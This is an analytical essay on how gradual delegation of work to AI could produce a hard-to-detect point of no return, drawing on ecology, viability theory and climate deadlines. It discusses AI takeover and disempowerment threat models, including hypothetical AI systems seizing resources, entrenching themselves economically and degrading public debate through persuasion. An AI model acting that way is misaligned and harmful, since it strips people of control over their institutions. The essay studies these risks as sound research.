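# Detecting a Point of No Return When Irreversibility Builds Up Gradually

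## Small steps and the loss of the ability to turn back

A point of no return is the moment after which someone can no longer restore an earlier condition with the time, money and other means they have. Some are easy to see, as when a dam bursts, but others come at the end of a long series of small changes, each of which someone could have undone at the time. Ecologists have studied such gradual changes in lakes, and philosophers have puzzled over how a series of harmless steps can add up to harm. In the last few years, AI risk researchers have taken up the same problem because people also hand work to AI in small steps.

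An imaginary insurance company employs forty people to assess claims. In the first year it buys an AI system that drafts letters to customers, and an assessor reads every letter before it goes out. In the second year the system starts to settle small claims by itself, and the assessors check one in twenty. Some assessors leave and the managers don't replace them. In the third year the company stops taking trainees because too little routine work is left for them to learn on. After that nobody updates the handbook on doubtful claims, because the system doesn't use it. By the eighth year the last people who ever assessed a claim without the system have retired. The company can no longer check the system's decisions, let alone do the work without it.

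The managers could have undone any of these steps within a few months of taking it. But the first step was easy to undo because of the forty assessors, and the later steps removed them. Stopping the trainee intake was easy to undo only while there were senior people to teach. So a manager who asks every year "could we reverse this year's change?" can correctly answer yes every time. At some point, though, the company loses the ability to go back to where it started, and it is hard to say in which year.

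Real companies have gone partway down this path and turned back. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reported that the carmaker had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that worked badly. Some were former Ford employees and others came from its suppliers. According to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, a Ford vice president, Charles Poon, said the company had not preserved its experienced engineers' knowledge before many of them left. Ford rebuilt a skill it had let decline but kept most of the delegation (the share of a kind of work that people hand to AI), and its AI cameras still inspect parts in 33 plants.

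The payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that it had relied too heavily on a chatbot. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, mentions this case and adds that nobody knows how common such reversals are. Careerminds, a firm that helps employers with layoffs and so has some interest in the result, surveyed human resources staff about AI-driven layoffs. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* reports that 32.9% of respondents said they had lost critical skills after the layoffs, and 28.1% said the remaining workforce could not fill the gap. Yet 35.6% of the organisations had already rehired for more than half of the roles they had cut. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that employers lost real skills but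 that most could still recover them.

An older case, which did not involve AI, went further. In the 2000s the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, needed to make a material code-named Fogbank for the first time since the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to do it. The trouble cost $69 million and delayed the refurbished warhead by at least a year. According to the report, the agency had kept few records and almost all the staff who knew the process had gone. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA denied having lost the knowledge, though it agreed that many experienced people had retired after the old plant closed. It said that it had since solved the problems and that the new Fogbank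 was at least as good as the original.

All three organisations managed to turn back with outside help. Ford hired from its suppliers, Klarna hired from the labour market, and NNSA drew on commercial firms and the rest of the nuclear weapons complex. The invented insurer could also hire assessors from a competitor, unless its competitors had taken the same steps in the same years, but a whole society has nobody outside it to hire from.

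### The worry about society as a whole

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that something like the insurer's story could happen to humanity. The title refers to the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of tasks to AI. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or any group of systems planning it.

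The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people because they have needed people to work. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit control, but Kulveit and his co-authors think that much of the protection has come from this dependence. It weakens once AI does the same work better or more cheaply. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one that lives on taxes from their wages. Investment in human skills also falls, as it did at the insurer when the trainees stopped coming. A firm or government that refuses to replace people with AI falls behind those that do.

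People would presumably notice some of this and try to stop it. According to the paper, however, the pressures spill over from one part of society to another. Citizens might want to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that gain from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Losing influence in the economy therefore makes it harder for people to use politics as a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become "effectively irreversible".

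That conclusion rests on an argument about incentives, and the paper contains no measurement of how close any society is to it. The paper is fairly open about this, and the research it calls for includes a search for "key thresholds or tipping points" beyond which human influence is critically compromised. It does not establish where such a threshold lies, or that one exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully distinguishes a low level of human influence at some date from a permanent loss of it. People could be numerous and prosperous and still have little say over where their civilisation goes, but the loss would be permanent only if the realistic means of restoring their influence had also gone for good.

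In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes by which AI might cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive route, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically a superintelligent system with the wrong goals taking over the world's resources. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms build up and interact until society has lost its resilience and a triggering event it would once have survived brings it down.

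Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. By then, years of AI-made propaganda, insecure devices, mass surveillance and job losses have worn down public trust and the economy. A cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too weak and divided to respond together. None of the earlier harms would have been an existential threat on its own. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but may be serious in total.

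The two accounts put the point of no return in different places. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, everybody sees a crash, but the ability to recover has already been lost by the time it comes. The scenario described by Kulveit and his co-authors doesn't require a crash. Shops could be full and elections could go on as before while voters matter less and less. This version seems to me harder to detect, since no single event would prompt anyone to look. It has also begun to reach the general public. CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* in October 2026.

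### Driver, stable state and feedback

Much of the vocabulary for slow changes with abrupt endings comes from ecology, where the standard example is a shallow lake. The lake starts with clear water and plants growing on the bottom. Each year, rain washes a little more phosphorus into it from the fertiliser on nearby fields. Phosphorus feeds algae, which make water green and murky, but the lake stays clear for a long time because the plants hold the mud in place, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. If a storm stirs up the mud, the water clears again within days or weeks.

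Then, after one more small increase in fertiliser, the algae grow thick enough to shade the bottom, and the plants there die back. Without them the mud stirs up easily and releases phosphorus that had settled there over the years, which feeds more algae. The lake turns murky, and it usually stays murky even if the farmers cut their fertiliser back to the previous year's amount.

Three terms describe what happened. The driver is the outside pressure that changes step by step, in this case the phosphorus flowing into the lake. A stable state is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The clear lake was in one stable state, as its recovery from storms showed. The murky lake is in another, so a small clean-up fails. Feedback occurs when a change has effects that strengthen or weaken it. It is balancing, or negative, when plants keep algae down, and reinforcing, or positive,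 when murky water kills the plants that would have cleared it. Ecologists can put the essentials into one short equation.

For AI, the natural candidate for the driver is the capability of the available systems. The stable state would be one in which people do enough of the work to stay good at it and can take over again when a system fails. The insurer's missing trainees are an example of reinforcing feedback, because fewer trainees now mean fewer skilled assessors later, and the company then has to delegate more. Ford's rehiring is an example of balancing feedback, because poor results from the AI tools led managers to bring back human expertise.

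Researchers disagree about how strong balancing feedback is in a whole society. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh use only reinforcing feedback, and so depict a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people have historically interpreted new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed their course. He expects the same with AI, perhaps with serious social conflict, so he expects the path to branch or even reverse.

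I would put "only" down as an overstatement.

Kasirzadeh describes a threshold past which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process, and Kulveit's group expects people to try to use the state to defend themselves. Both accounts include resistance and predict that it will weaken. Jedlička's objection still counts against that prediction, because neither paper shows how quickly resistance would weaken compared with how quickly a worried public would react.

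The company cases give some support to each side. Managers noticed the problems and reversed course, but they did so because the AI had performed worse than they had hoped, which will happen less often as systems improve. Ford's correction also needed people who could tell that the tools were failing and knew how to fix them. Delegation wears away this human skill, which was part of the balancing feedback.

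### Three questions about a threshold

The first question is whether a threshold exists. Reinforcing feedback can produce a sharp one, as in the lake, but doesn't always. The insurer's ability to go back might shrink a little every year as the cost of return climbs, with no sudden break. Even then, the cost would at some point exceed what the company could pay. For AI, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) and *The enrichment paradox* (2026) both propose thresholds in the loss of human capacity, though the latter acknowledges that current evidence does not support its critical threshold.

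A threshold, if there is one, may be hard to see in advance. Someone who measures only the lake's clarity will find little wrong until late in the process, and the insurer's reports might show claims settled faster and at lower cost every year while the company loses the ability to work without the system. Kasirzadeh wants oversight bodies to detect when accumulated harms approach a critical threshold, but she lists the signals for detecting this among the open questions and leaves the setting of threshold values to other work. There is therefore no agreed way yet to do the monitoring she recommends. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) has a similar gap. It warns that people might not detect small losses of control before they have ceded authority, then expresses the hope that methods like time series forecasting could infer disempowerment before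 the worst effects.

Even a correct warning is of little use if it comes too late to act on. If it takes five years to train a claims assessor and the last person able to teach the work retires in two, the insurer can't finish training a replacement in time, even if it is warned today. In the case of Fogbank, NNSA did see the trouble coming. GAO records that the agency had named the manufacture of Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks and had planned a new plant, trials in an existing pilot plant and work on a substitute material. But the new plant started about a year late, the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and the substitute came only at a late stage.

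An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A lake can have a sharp threshold and give no usable sign of it, and a clear sign can come too late for anyone to respond. The answers also depend on whose ability to turn back is at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It notes that one group can have control while another has lost it, and that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The insurer's system isn't seeking control, and the company's shareholders may be content. But the claims department can't go back, and perhaps neither can a customer who wants a person to look at a refused claim.

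## What makes a point a point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a planner should care about the date when the people trying to reduce the danger from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He thinks people who worry about AI often ask instead about the takeover, the later date when AI systems will have firm political control of the world. He had career choices in mind. Someone starting a long training to work on AI safety needs to know whether there will still be anything useful to do when they finish, and they can't learn that from the date of the takeover.

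Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a laboratory still keeps its superhuman AI system confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and competitors will soon release their own. Those systems might need years to conquer anything, but there is no time left to convince the competitors of the risk. In the second, fairly limited AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. In all three cases, humans would still hold every important office. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made a similar point about climate change, where the effects come long after the causes. Ord advised people to think about "the time when you can do something about it".

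### A falling ball and a net

One critic commenting on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* accepted the practical advice but objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a fact about the world. The critic thought it was part of a planner's model of the world, because it makes sense only relative to a class of interventions.

The critic's example is a one-kilogram ball falling to the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what someone has to stop it with. If they have a net, it will break if the ball arrives with too much momentum (the critic speaks of force, but the arithmetic needs momentum). The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so the point of no return comes at two seconds with a net that can take 19.6 units and at four seconds with a net twice as strong. A ball dropped from 100 metres lands after about four and a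 half seconds, so with a net that can take 45 units there is no point of no return before it lands. The critic says it would be odd to treat the point as already given and use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

Kokotajlo agreed with almost all of this, but said that he had not made the mistake himself and that the post had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group with some influence now that it could lose. The critic replied that influence in the real world is complicated, and that it would be surprising if it ended at any identifiable moment. For someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo, the critic argued, most of the loss should already have happened. In the critic's account, some influence was lost when OpenAI started, some when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to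 discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that he meant a loss relative to the influence people have today. The point comes when most of the little they have left is gone, even if they had far more five years ago.

This is a sensible answer for someone choosing a career, who can't use the influence that Wiener had. It works badly for monitoring a slow decline, because the baseline moves. Suppose that human influence over some institution halves every five years, and that "mostly dries up" means a fall to a tenth of the present level. The fall takes about seventeen years. An observer in 2026 will put the point of no return in 2043, an observer in 2043 will put it in 2060, and no observer will report that it has passed. The insurance managers who asked each year whether they could reverse that year's change had the same problem. A monitor has to decide at the start which condition would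 have to be restored, and not change it later.

Another participant in the thread raised the opposite difficulty. If "could" covers everything that is physically possible, there is basically never a point of no return, because somebody could always type in the code of a friendly superintelligence. But nobody knows what to type, so a means counts only if the actor knows how to use it or could learn to in time.

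### The definition

A point of no return is the moment after which a given actor can no longer restore a given condition with given means, within a given cost limit and by a given deadline. Leaving any of these unspecified leaves the date undefined.

The insurer's point of no return depends on how long the managers can wait, how much they can spend, and whether they can hire from outside. They want to be able to restore a claims department of forty people who can work without the AI system. Suppose that one experienced assessor can train two newcomers in five years, and that nobody leaves in the meantime. The number of assessors can then triple every five years. To have forty within five years, the managers need at least fourteen experienced people at the start. If they can wait ten years, five are enough, because the first trainees can train others. If they can wait ten years but can afford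 to train only thirty newcomers, they need ten. If they can also hire from a competitor, they can restore the department even after their last assessor has left, as long as the competitor still has some.

So the same company, losing the same people in the same order, can pass its point of no return when it drops below fourteen assessors, below ten or below five, or never pass it. Nobody in the office would notice anything special on the day a retirement cut the number from fourteen to thirteen. The boundary is sharp only because the example uses exact numbers, and real boundaries are vaguer.

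A deadline can be a length of time or a calendar date. If the deadline is "within five years of starting," a company with a stable staff can postpone the decision indefinitely. But if the deadline is "by 2035" and retraining takes five years, the last chance to begin is in 2030, even if nothing gets worse before then.

The cost limit is the hardest term to define because it often depends on what people are willing to tolerate. In Kokotajlo's second example, a government could physically slow AI down, but the opposition is too strong. Opposition can weaken, for instance after a bad accident, so a point of no return that depends on it may turn out not to have been one. It is harder to overcome a loss of expertise after experts have retired without training successors. A claim that a society has passed the point of no return, or soon will, is therefore much more useful if the obstacle is specified.

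### A lake with a manager

In *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, Martin (2004) expressed most of these terms mathematically. She applied viability theory, which deals with systems that someone is trying to keep within limits, to lakes that can turn from clear to murky as phosphorus runs in from farms.

The state of the system, written x, consists of two numbers. One is L, the amount of phosphorus that flows into the lake each year, and the other is P, the amount already in the water. A manager acts on the system through a control, u, which is the speed at which the inflow goes up or down. The state then changes according to a rule of the form

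dx/dt = f(x, u),

where f describes how the lake behaves. The manager can choose any control from an admissible set, and may switch between them, but can't cut the inflow as fast as she likes because farmers need time to change their methods.

The desired set, K, contains every state the manager would accept. In this model, the inflow must be high enough for the farms to make a profit, and the phosphorus in the water must be low enough for the lake to count as clear. In one set of calculations, the inflow may range from 0.1 to 1, the phosphorus in the water may be at most 0.5, and the inflow can change by at most 0.1 per unit of time. Cutting the inflow from its highest permitted level to its lowest therefore takes at least nine units of time, during which phosphorus keeps entering the lake. The time horizon, T, is 50 units.

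Some states in K are already lost. The water is clear and the farms are profitable, but so much phosphorus is on its way that the lake will turn murky even if the manager immediately starts cutting as fast as possible. Other states are safe, meaning that at least one course of action keeps the lake clear and the farms profitable until T. The set of safe states is the viability kernel. Where it covers only part of K, its edge is a curve along which only the fastest possible cut keeps the lake and farms safe. This puts Kokotajlo's argument in a form one can calculate. The lost states lie between the kernel's edge and the edge of K.

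A loss that can't be avoided may still be temporary, so Martin introduces a cost of restoration. A path the lake could take has zero cost if the lake and the farms never leave the desired set. If they leave and come back, the cost is finite, and in the simplest version it is the time they spend outside. If they are still outside at T, the cost is infinite. The cost of a state is the lowest cost of any path that starts from it. This divides all possible states into three zones: those where the manager can avoid the loss, those where she can't avoid it but can repair it in time, and those where she can do neither. The point of no return is the entry into the third zone, where the cost is infinite. For a manager with a limited budget, it comes sooner, when the cost of the state exceeds the budget.

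Martin defines resilience to a shock of a given size as the inverse of the cost of restoring the lake from the worst state that shock could push it into. If even that state is in the kernel, the cost is zero and the resilience is infinite. If the shock could push the lake into the zone of infinite cost, the resilience is zero, even if the lake is perfectly clear now. Kasirzadeh's imagined society of 2040 is in roughly this position shortly before the cyberattack.

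The boundaries move when the manager's options change, even if the phosphorus, mud and algae stay the same. If she can cut the inflow faster, the kernel grows, because she can save the lake from states where a slower manager couldn't. If she can't change the inflow at all, the kernel shrinks to the states that are safe under a constant inflow.

Whether a lake can recover also depends partly on what losses the farmers around it will accept. Martin compares two cost rules. Under the first, the farmers refuse any loss, so the best the manager can do is cut the inflow to their break-even level and hold it there. Under the second, the manager weighs the farmers' losses against the time the lake spends murky. The best plan is then to cut the inflow below break-even for a while, so that the lake recovers faster, and let the farmers return to profit afterwards. The more weight the lake gets, the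 deeper the temporary cut. In one type of lake, the second rule gives every state a finite cost, while the first leaves some states with no acceptable way back.

Martin's model has two limitations. Its cost leaves out what the manager spends, because it assumes that the institution in charge can pay for any admissible control. For the insurer and most governments, that expense is often the deciding factor, so a user would have to add it. The method also requires the rule f, and Martin notes that researchers have great difficulty estimating the parameters even for lakes, which they have studied for decades. Nobody has a comparable rule for a society that is handing its work to AI. We can still use the method to work out which questions to ask about such a society, but we can't yet use it to date the point of no return.

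### A date for climate policy

Climate scientists have a usable rule for identifying a point of no return, and some have used it to work out dates. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) gives 2035 as the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions and still have a 67% probability of keeping global warming below 2 K (two degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level) in 2100.

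The estimate comes from a small model that reproduces the average and spread of a large collection of full climate models. It calculates carbon dioxide in the air from emissions, and temperature from carbon dioxide, with random variation to represent the uncertainty. In the simulations, emissions grow by 1% a year until governments act. From that starting year, the share of renewable energy rises by two percentage points a year from its 2015 level of 14%, so the whole transition takes 43 years. As the starting year is moved later, fewer simulated futures stay below the limit. The point of no return is the starting year at which their share falls below 67%.

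Each of the terms in the definition has a counterpart here. The condition is the temperature limit, the deadline is 2100, and the means are the speed of the energy transition and any technology for taking carbon dioxide out of the air. The actor is whoever sets climate policy for the world, which is a generous simplification. There is also a new term, the risk that the actor will accept. No one can promise to keep warming below 2 K, so "can restore" has to mean "can restore with at least such and such a probability". A change in any of these moves the date:

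| Limit in 2100 | Required probability | Yearly rise in renewable share | Large-scale carbon removal | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 K | 67% | 2 points | no | 2035 |
| 2 K | 67% | 5 points | no | 2045 |
| 2 K | 67% | 2 points | yes | 2042 |
| 2 K | 95% | 2 points | no | 2022 |
| 1.5 K | 67% | 2 points | no | 2018 |
| 1.5 K | 67% | 2 points | yes | 2026 |

The first two rows differ by ten years, although the climate and the amount of carbon that the world can still emit are the same in both. Aengenheyster and colleagues put that amount at 424 billion tonnes from 2015 onwards for a 67% chance of staying within the 2 K limit. The rows differ because a slow transition uses up more of it. If governments had started in 2025, the two-point policy would have led to emissions of 335 billion tonnes and the five-point policy to 183 billion, so a government that can move faster can start later.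 If it could stop all emissions overnight, it could wait until the 2050s.

Acceptable risk matters even more than speed. A planner who insists on a 95% probability of staying within the limit, instead of 67%, has thirteen fewer years to act. The definition of "pre-industrial" also has an effect. Measuring warming from the eighteenth century instead of the nineteenth moved one of the dates for the 1.5 K limit from 2022 to 2016.

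Nothing special happens in the atmosphere in 2035. If governments started the two-point policy in 2040 instead, the probability of staying below 2 K would be 47%. The probability falls by about four percentage points for each year of delay, and 2035 is when it reaches a threshold that somebody chose. This supports Kokotajlo's critic, who expected a gradual loss with no natural moment at which to say that it all went wrong. But a chosen date can still be useful. Henk Dijkstra, who co-wrote the study, hoped that a deadline would make politicians feel the urgency, according to Utrecht University's announcement, *Deadline for climate action*. The danger is that the public hears the date without its conditions. The announcement's full headline includes the phrase "act decisively before 2035", which a hurried reader could take to mean that 2034 is soon enough for any policy and any target.

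These dates are from 2018 and are no longer current. The 2018 and 2022 deadlines have passed, and the 2026 one is passing now. The calculation starts from emissions in 2015 and rests on CMIP5, a generation of climate models that CMIP6 has since replaced. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published new estimates of the remaining carbon budget that supersede the figure of 424 billion tonnes. According to the paper, the dates may be a little too optimistic because the model treats gases other than carbon dioxide very roughly. A 10% error in one of the model's time scales could also shift a date by three or four years, which is small compared with the ten or thirteen years that come from the choice of policy and risk.

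### What a point of no return is not

The catastrophe is a separate event from the point of no return and can come long after it. In the climate example, the last chance to start comes 65 years before the target year. The catastrophe can also come first. A lake may turn murky while its manager still has years to save it, and Ford's AI tools had already worked badly by the time its managers brought the engineers back. A visible failure may even help if it comes early enough, because it draws attention to the problem.

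A tipping point is the value of the driver at which a stable state disappears. It depends only on the system, whereas a point of no return also depends on an actor. Either can occur without the other. Aengenheyster's model has no tipping point, since temperature responds smoothly to emissions, but it still yields a last year for action. Conversely, a lake manager can briefly let the inflow rise above the tipping value without passing a point of no return, provided she lowers it before the phosphorus in the water catches up. This matters for AI because a smooth decline in human skill could also end in a point of no return, yet people sometimes argue about whether society has a tipping point as though that would settle whether there is a point of no return.

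It is harder to say when a difficult return becomes impossible. In Martin's lakes, the difference depends on how quickly a lake gets rid of its phosphorus. One type shows hysteresis. After it turns murky, the manager has to cut the phosphorus inflow well below the level at which the trouble began, but then the water clears. Another type stays murky even with no inflow at all. A manager who can only control the inflow cannot restore this second type, but someone who could take phosphorus straight out of the water might.

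The point of no return is less clear-cut for organisations, because it depends more on the cost limit. NNSA could afford the $69 million that the trouble with Fogbank cost, and it could wait for the warhead, so it had not passed a point of no return. If its limit had been $50 million, or if the warhead had been needed on the original date, it would have passed that point, even though the same staff had retired and its engineers would have seen no difference in the plant.

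## How steady pressure can produce a sudden change that is hard to reverse

In Martin's model, a murky lake's chance of recovery depends on how quickly the lake gets rid of its phosphorus. The same property decides whether the lake has a threshold in the first place. Martin describes the phosphorus in the water with one equation, a simplified version of an earlier model by Carpenter and others. With phosphorus measured in convenient units, it is

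dP/dt = L − bP + P^q/(1 + P^q).

As before, P is the phosphorus in the water and L is the inflow. dP/dt is the rate at which P changes, and bP is the loss of phosphorus by flowing out or sinking to the bottom. If nothing replaced the lost phosphorus, a lake would retain 67% of its phosphorus after one unit of time with b = 0.4, 45% with b = 0.8, and 5% with b = 3.

The last term is the phosphorus that comes back out of the mud, which provides the reinforcing feedback. The exponent q determines how abruptly this recycling increases as P rises, and Martin uses a very abrupt q = 8. The mud releases less than half a percent of its maximum at P = 0.5, half at P = 1, and 96% at P = 1.5.

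### Finding the critical inflows

The phosphorus level stays constant when dP/dt is zero, which means that

L = bP − P^8/(1 + P^8).

The right-hand side is the inflow that the lake can absorb at a given phosphorus level. In a lake with b = 0.8, it first rises with P, because a lake with more phosphorus also loses more. Above a certain level it falls, because each extra bit of phosphorus in the water increases the release from the mud by more than it increases the lake's losses. It rises again once the mud is releasing nearly all it can. The curve's peak is the largest inflow at which the lake can stay clear, and its trough is the smallest inflow at which the lake can stay murky. On the falling stretch between them the lake can't settle, because any small rise in phosphorus leads to a further rise.

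The slope of the curve is zero at both the peak and the trough:

b − 8P^7/(1 + P^8)^2 = 0.

For b = 0.8 the solutions are P = 0.737 and P = 1.247. Putting them into the formula for L gives critical inflows of 0.51 and 0.14.

Suppose the farms around this lake raise their inflow in steps of 0.01, and wait after each step until the lake has settled. The step from 0.49 to 0.50 raises the phosphorus in the water from 0.65 to 0.68. The next step, to 0.51, is the same size, but the lake no longer has a clear state to settle in, and the phosphorus eventually climbs to 1.88. If the farms undo that step, it falls only to 1.87. If they keep cutting, the phosphorus is still 1.30 at an inflow of 0.15. At 0.14 the murky state disappears too, and the phosphorus drops below 0.2.

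The inflow of 0.51 is this lake's tipping point, and the gap between 0.51 and 0.14 is its hysteresis. The farmers have to cut their inflow by more than 70% to undo the effect of one small increase. In Martin's calculations they break even at 0.1, so they can just afford it. If they broke even at 0.2, the lake would follow the same equation, but a manager who refused to let them make a loss could never clear it.

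In a lake with b = 0.4, the clear state disappears at an inflow of 0.23. By the same calculation, it would return only at an inflow of −0.38. Inflow can't be negative, so cutting the inflow alone never restores this lake. Even with no inflow, the mud keeps the phosphorus level at about 2.5. If someone stopped the inflow and also removed enough phosphorus from the water to bring the level below about 0.94, the lake would then clear by itself.

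With b = 3, there is no peak or trough. The recycling curve is never steeper than about 2.03, so extra phosphorus always increases the loss more than the recycling. As the farms increase their inflow, the water gradually gets murkier, and an extra 0.1 of inflow never raises the settled phosphorus level by much more than 0.1. When the farmers cut back, the phosphorus level falls along the same path.

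| Loss rate b | Clear state disappears above | Murky state disappears below | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.23 | −0.38 | jumps, and no cut in inflow brings it back |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.14 | jumps, and returns after a deep cut |
| 2 | 1.501 | 1.500 | jumps in theory, but the gap is negligible |
| 3 | none | none | changes smoothly in both directions |

Martin uses b = 2 as the example of a reversible lake, which is right for practical purposes, although the tipping point disappears only above b = 2.03. Below b = 0.69, no cut in inflow is enough to reverse the change.

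All four lakes have the same reinforcing feedback and differ only in how strongly the loss of phosphorus counteracts it. Similarly, finding a reinforcing feedback in the way people delegate work to AI is not enough to show that there is a tipping point. The feedback also has to be stronger than whatever opposes it, at least over some range.

### Shocks

The lake in this example tips because its clear state disappears. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or stability of a system's states a bifurcation. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this bifurcation-induced tipping from two other routes. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push a system out of a stable state that still exists. In rate-induced tipping, the driver changes too fast for the system to keep up. One system can combine these routes.

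In the lake with b = 0.8, a shock can cause the sudden change. At an inflow of 0.4, the clear lake has a phosphorus level of 0.51 and recovers from any disturbance that leaves the level below 0.92. At an inflow of 0.5, the clear lake's level is 0.68 and the limit falls to 0.79. The lake recovers from a flood that adds 0.2 to the level at the lower inflow, but at the higher inflow the same flood turns it murky, and it stays murky unless the farmers cut their inflow to 0.14.

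Above an inflow of 0.51, the lake turns murky even without a flood, so 0.51 is only an upper limit on the safe inflow. Below it, whether the lake tips depends on how large and frequent the floods are and how long the lake has to stay clear. Anyone publishing a safe inflow would first have to choose an acceptable risk, as Aengenheyster and colleagues did for the climate.

With enough time, a system can tip in this way even if the driver never changes. Ashwin and colleagues mention a simple climate model by Sutera in which random disturbances alone move the Earth between a warm and a cold state, typically after about 100,000 years. Nobody could find a critical value of the driver from a record of these shifts, because the driver had nothing to do with their timing.

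### Changes that come too fast

A stable state often moves as the driver changes, and the system has to follow it. Ashwin and colleagues worked out how far behind it falls in the simplest case, where the stable state moves at a constant speed and the system closes a fixed share of the gap per unit of time. The system then settles at a distance of

lag = speed of the stable state / recovery rate.

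A system that lags behind changing conditions tips if the lag exceeds the distance from which it can still recover. For example, suppose a team closes a tenth of the gap each year between what it knows and what its job requires. If the requirements rise by one point a year, the team eventually settles ten points behind. If they rise by two points a year, it would settle twenty points behind. But if a team more than fifteen points behind can no longer learn on the job, the faster rise leaves it unable to catch up, while the slower one does no harm. This happens even though the team could have reached every skill level the job requires if the requirements had risen more slowly.

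*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) studies a more realistic case, a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. The animals do well on low vegetation but graze less once it becomes overgrown, because it is then poorer food and may hide predators. If the plants start to grow faster, the herd can normally increase and keep them short. But if their growth speeds up too quickly, the plants become overgrown before the herd has increased enough to stop them. The animals then eat less and their numbers fall, which lets the plants grow taller still.

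In one pair of simulations, the plants' maximum growth rate rises from 0.75 to 1.35 per day. The herd survives the slower rise but dies out when the rise is twice as fast. A stable state with a large herd exists at every growth rate in this range, so there is no tipping point in the sense of a critical growth rate. Instead, there is a critical speed, which depends on the size of the rise. In these simulations, a rise from 0.75 endangers the herd only if it ends above about 1.08, however fast it is.

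O'Keeffe and Wieczorek also simulated what happens if the driver goes back down. In some cases the reversal saves the herd. In others the herd starts collapsing before the growth rate peaks, and the reversal comes too late. They call these cases "points of no return", meaning combinations of the size and speed of a change for which a reversal of a given shape doesn't help. This fits the definition of a point of no return in terms of an actor's means, with the reversal as the only means available. They also identify a case in which a quick reversal itself tips a system that would have survived if the driver had stayed high.

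The critical speed can sometimes be written as a formula. Hennessy, Popović and Sattar (2026), in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction*, derived one for predators and prey in a shrinking habitat. Their prey has a minimum viable density, below which it dies out. The driver is the ratio of the prey's normal density to the largest density the habitat can support, and it rises as the habitat shrinks. To a first approximation, the critical speed is

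r = (1 − a)(2 − a)δ/2.

Here a is the minimum viable density as a fraction of the normal one, and δ is the distance from the driver's starting value to a value at which coexistence of the two species becomes unstable. With a = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the critical speed is about 0.019 per average predator lifetime. In the example that Hennessy and colleagues plot, both species survive when the driver rises by 0.01 per lifetime, and both die out when it rises by 0.03. The critical speed depends on the population. A population that starts twice as far from the unstable value can withstand a change about twice as fast, and one whose minimum density is close to its normal density can withstand only a very slow one.

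In an older model of the same kind, populations crashed to almost nothing when the habitat shrank too fast, but then recovered, because extinction was not a stable state. Hennessy and colleagues made extinction stable by adding the minimum viable density. A change that is too fast for a system to keep up with can therefore do only temporary damage if the system has no other stable state to settle into.

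The speed of change alone can't tip Martin's lake when inflow is its only driver. According to O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, speed can tip a system described by a single variable only if the system's old stable state lies outside the range of starting points that lead to the new one. In the lake, a rise in inflow moves the clear state to a higher phosphorus level, closer to the limit beyond which the lake turns murky. A lake that lags behind this change has less phosphorus than the new clear state, so it is farther from the limit. Speed can be dangerous when the lag instead leaves a system on the side nearer the limit.

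### Do real ecosystems have thresholds?

Shallow lakes are the textbook example of a system with two stable states, and the biology behind this is well understood. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) includes fish in the feedbacks between plants, mud and algae. Fish in a murky lake stir up the bottom as they search for food, and they eat the tiny animals that would otherwise keep the algae down.

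Models that include much more of this biology behave like the single equation. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* reports that a detailed ecosystem model has two stable states when between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus enter each square metre of lake per day. Once the simulated lake turns murky, the inflow has to fall to about a third of the level that triggered the change before the water clears. This is good evidence that the simple equation's behaviour isn't an artefact of leaving out the fish, but weaker evidence about real lakes, because modellers build the same feedbacks into detailed models.

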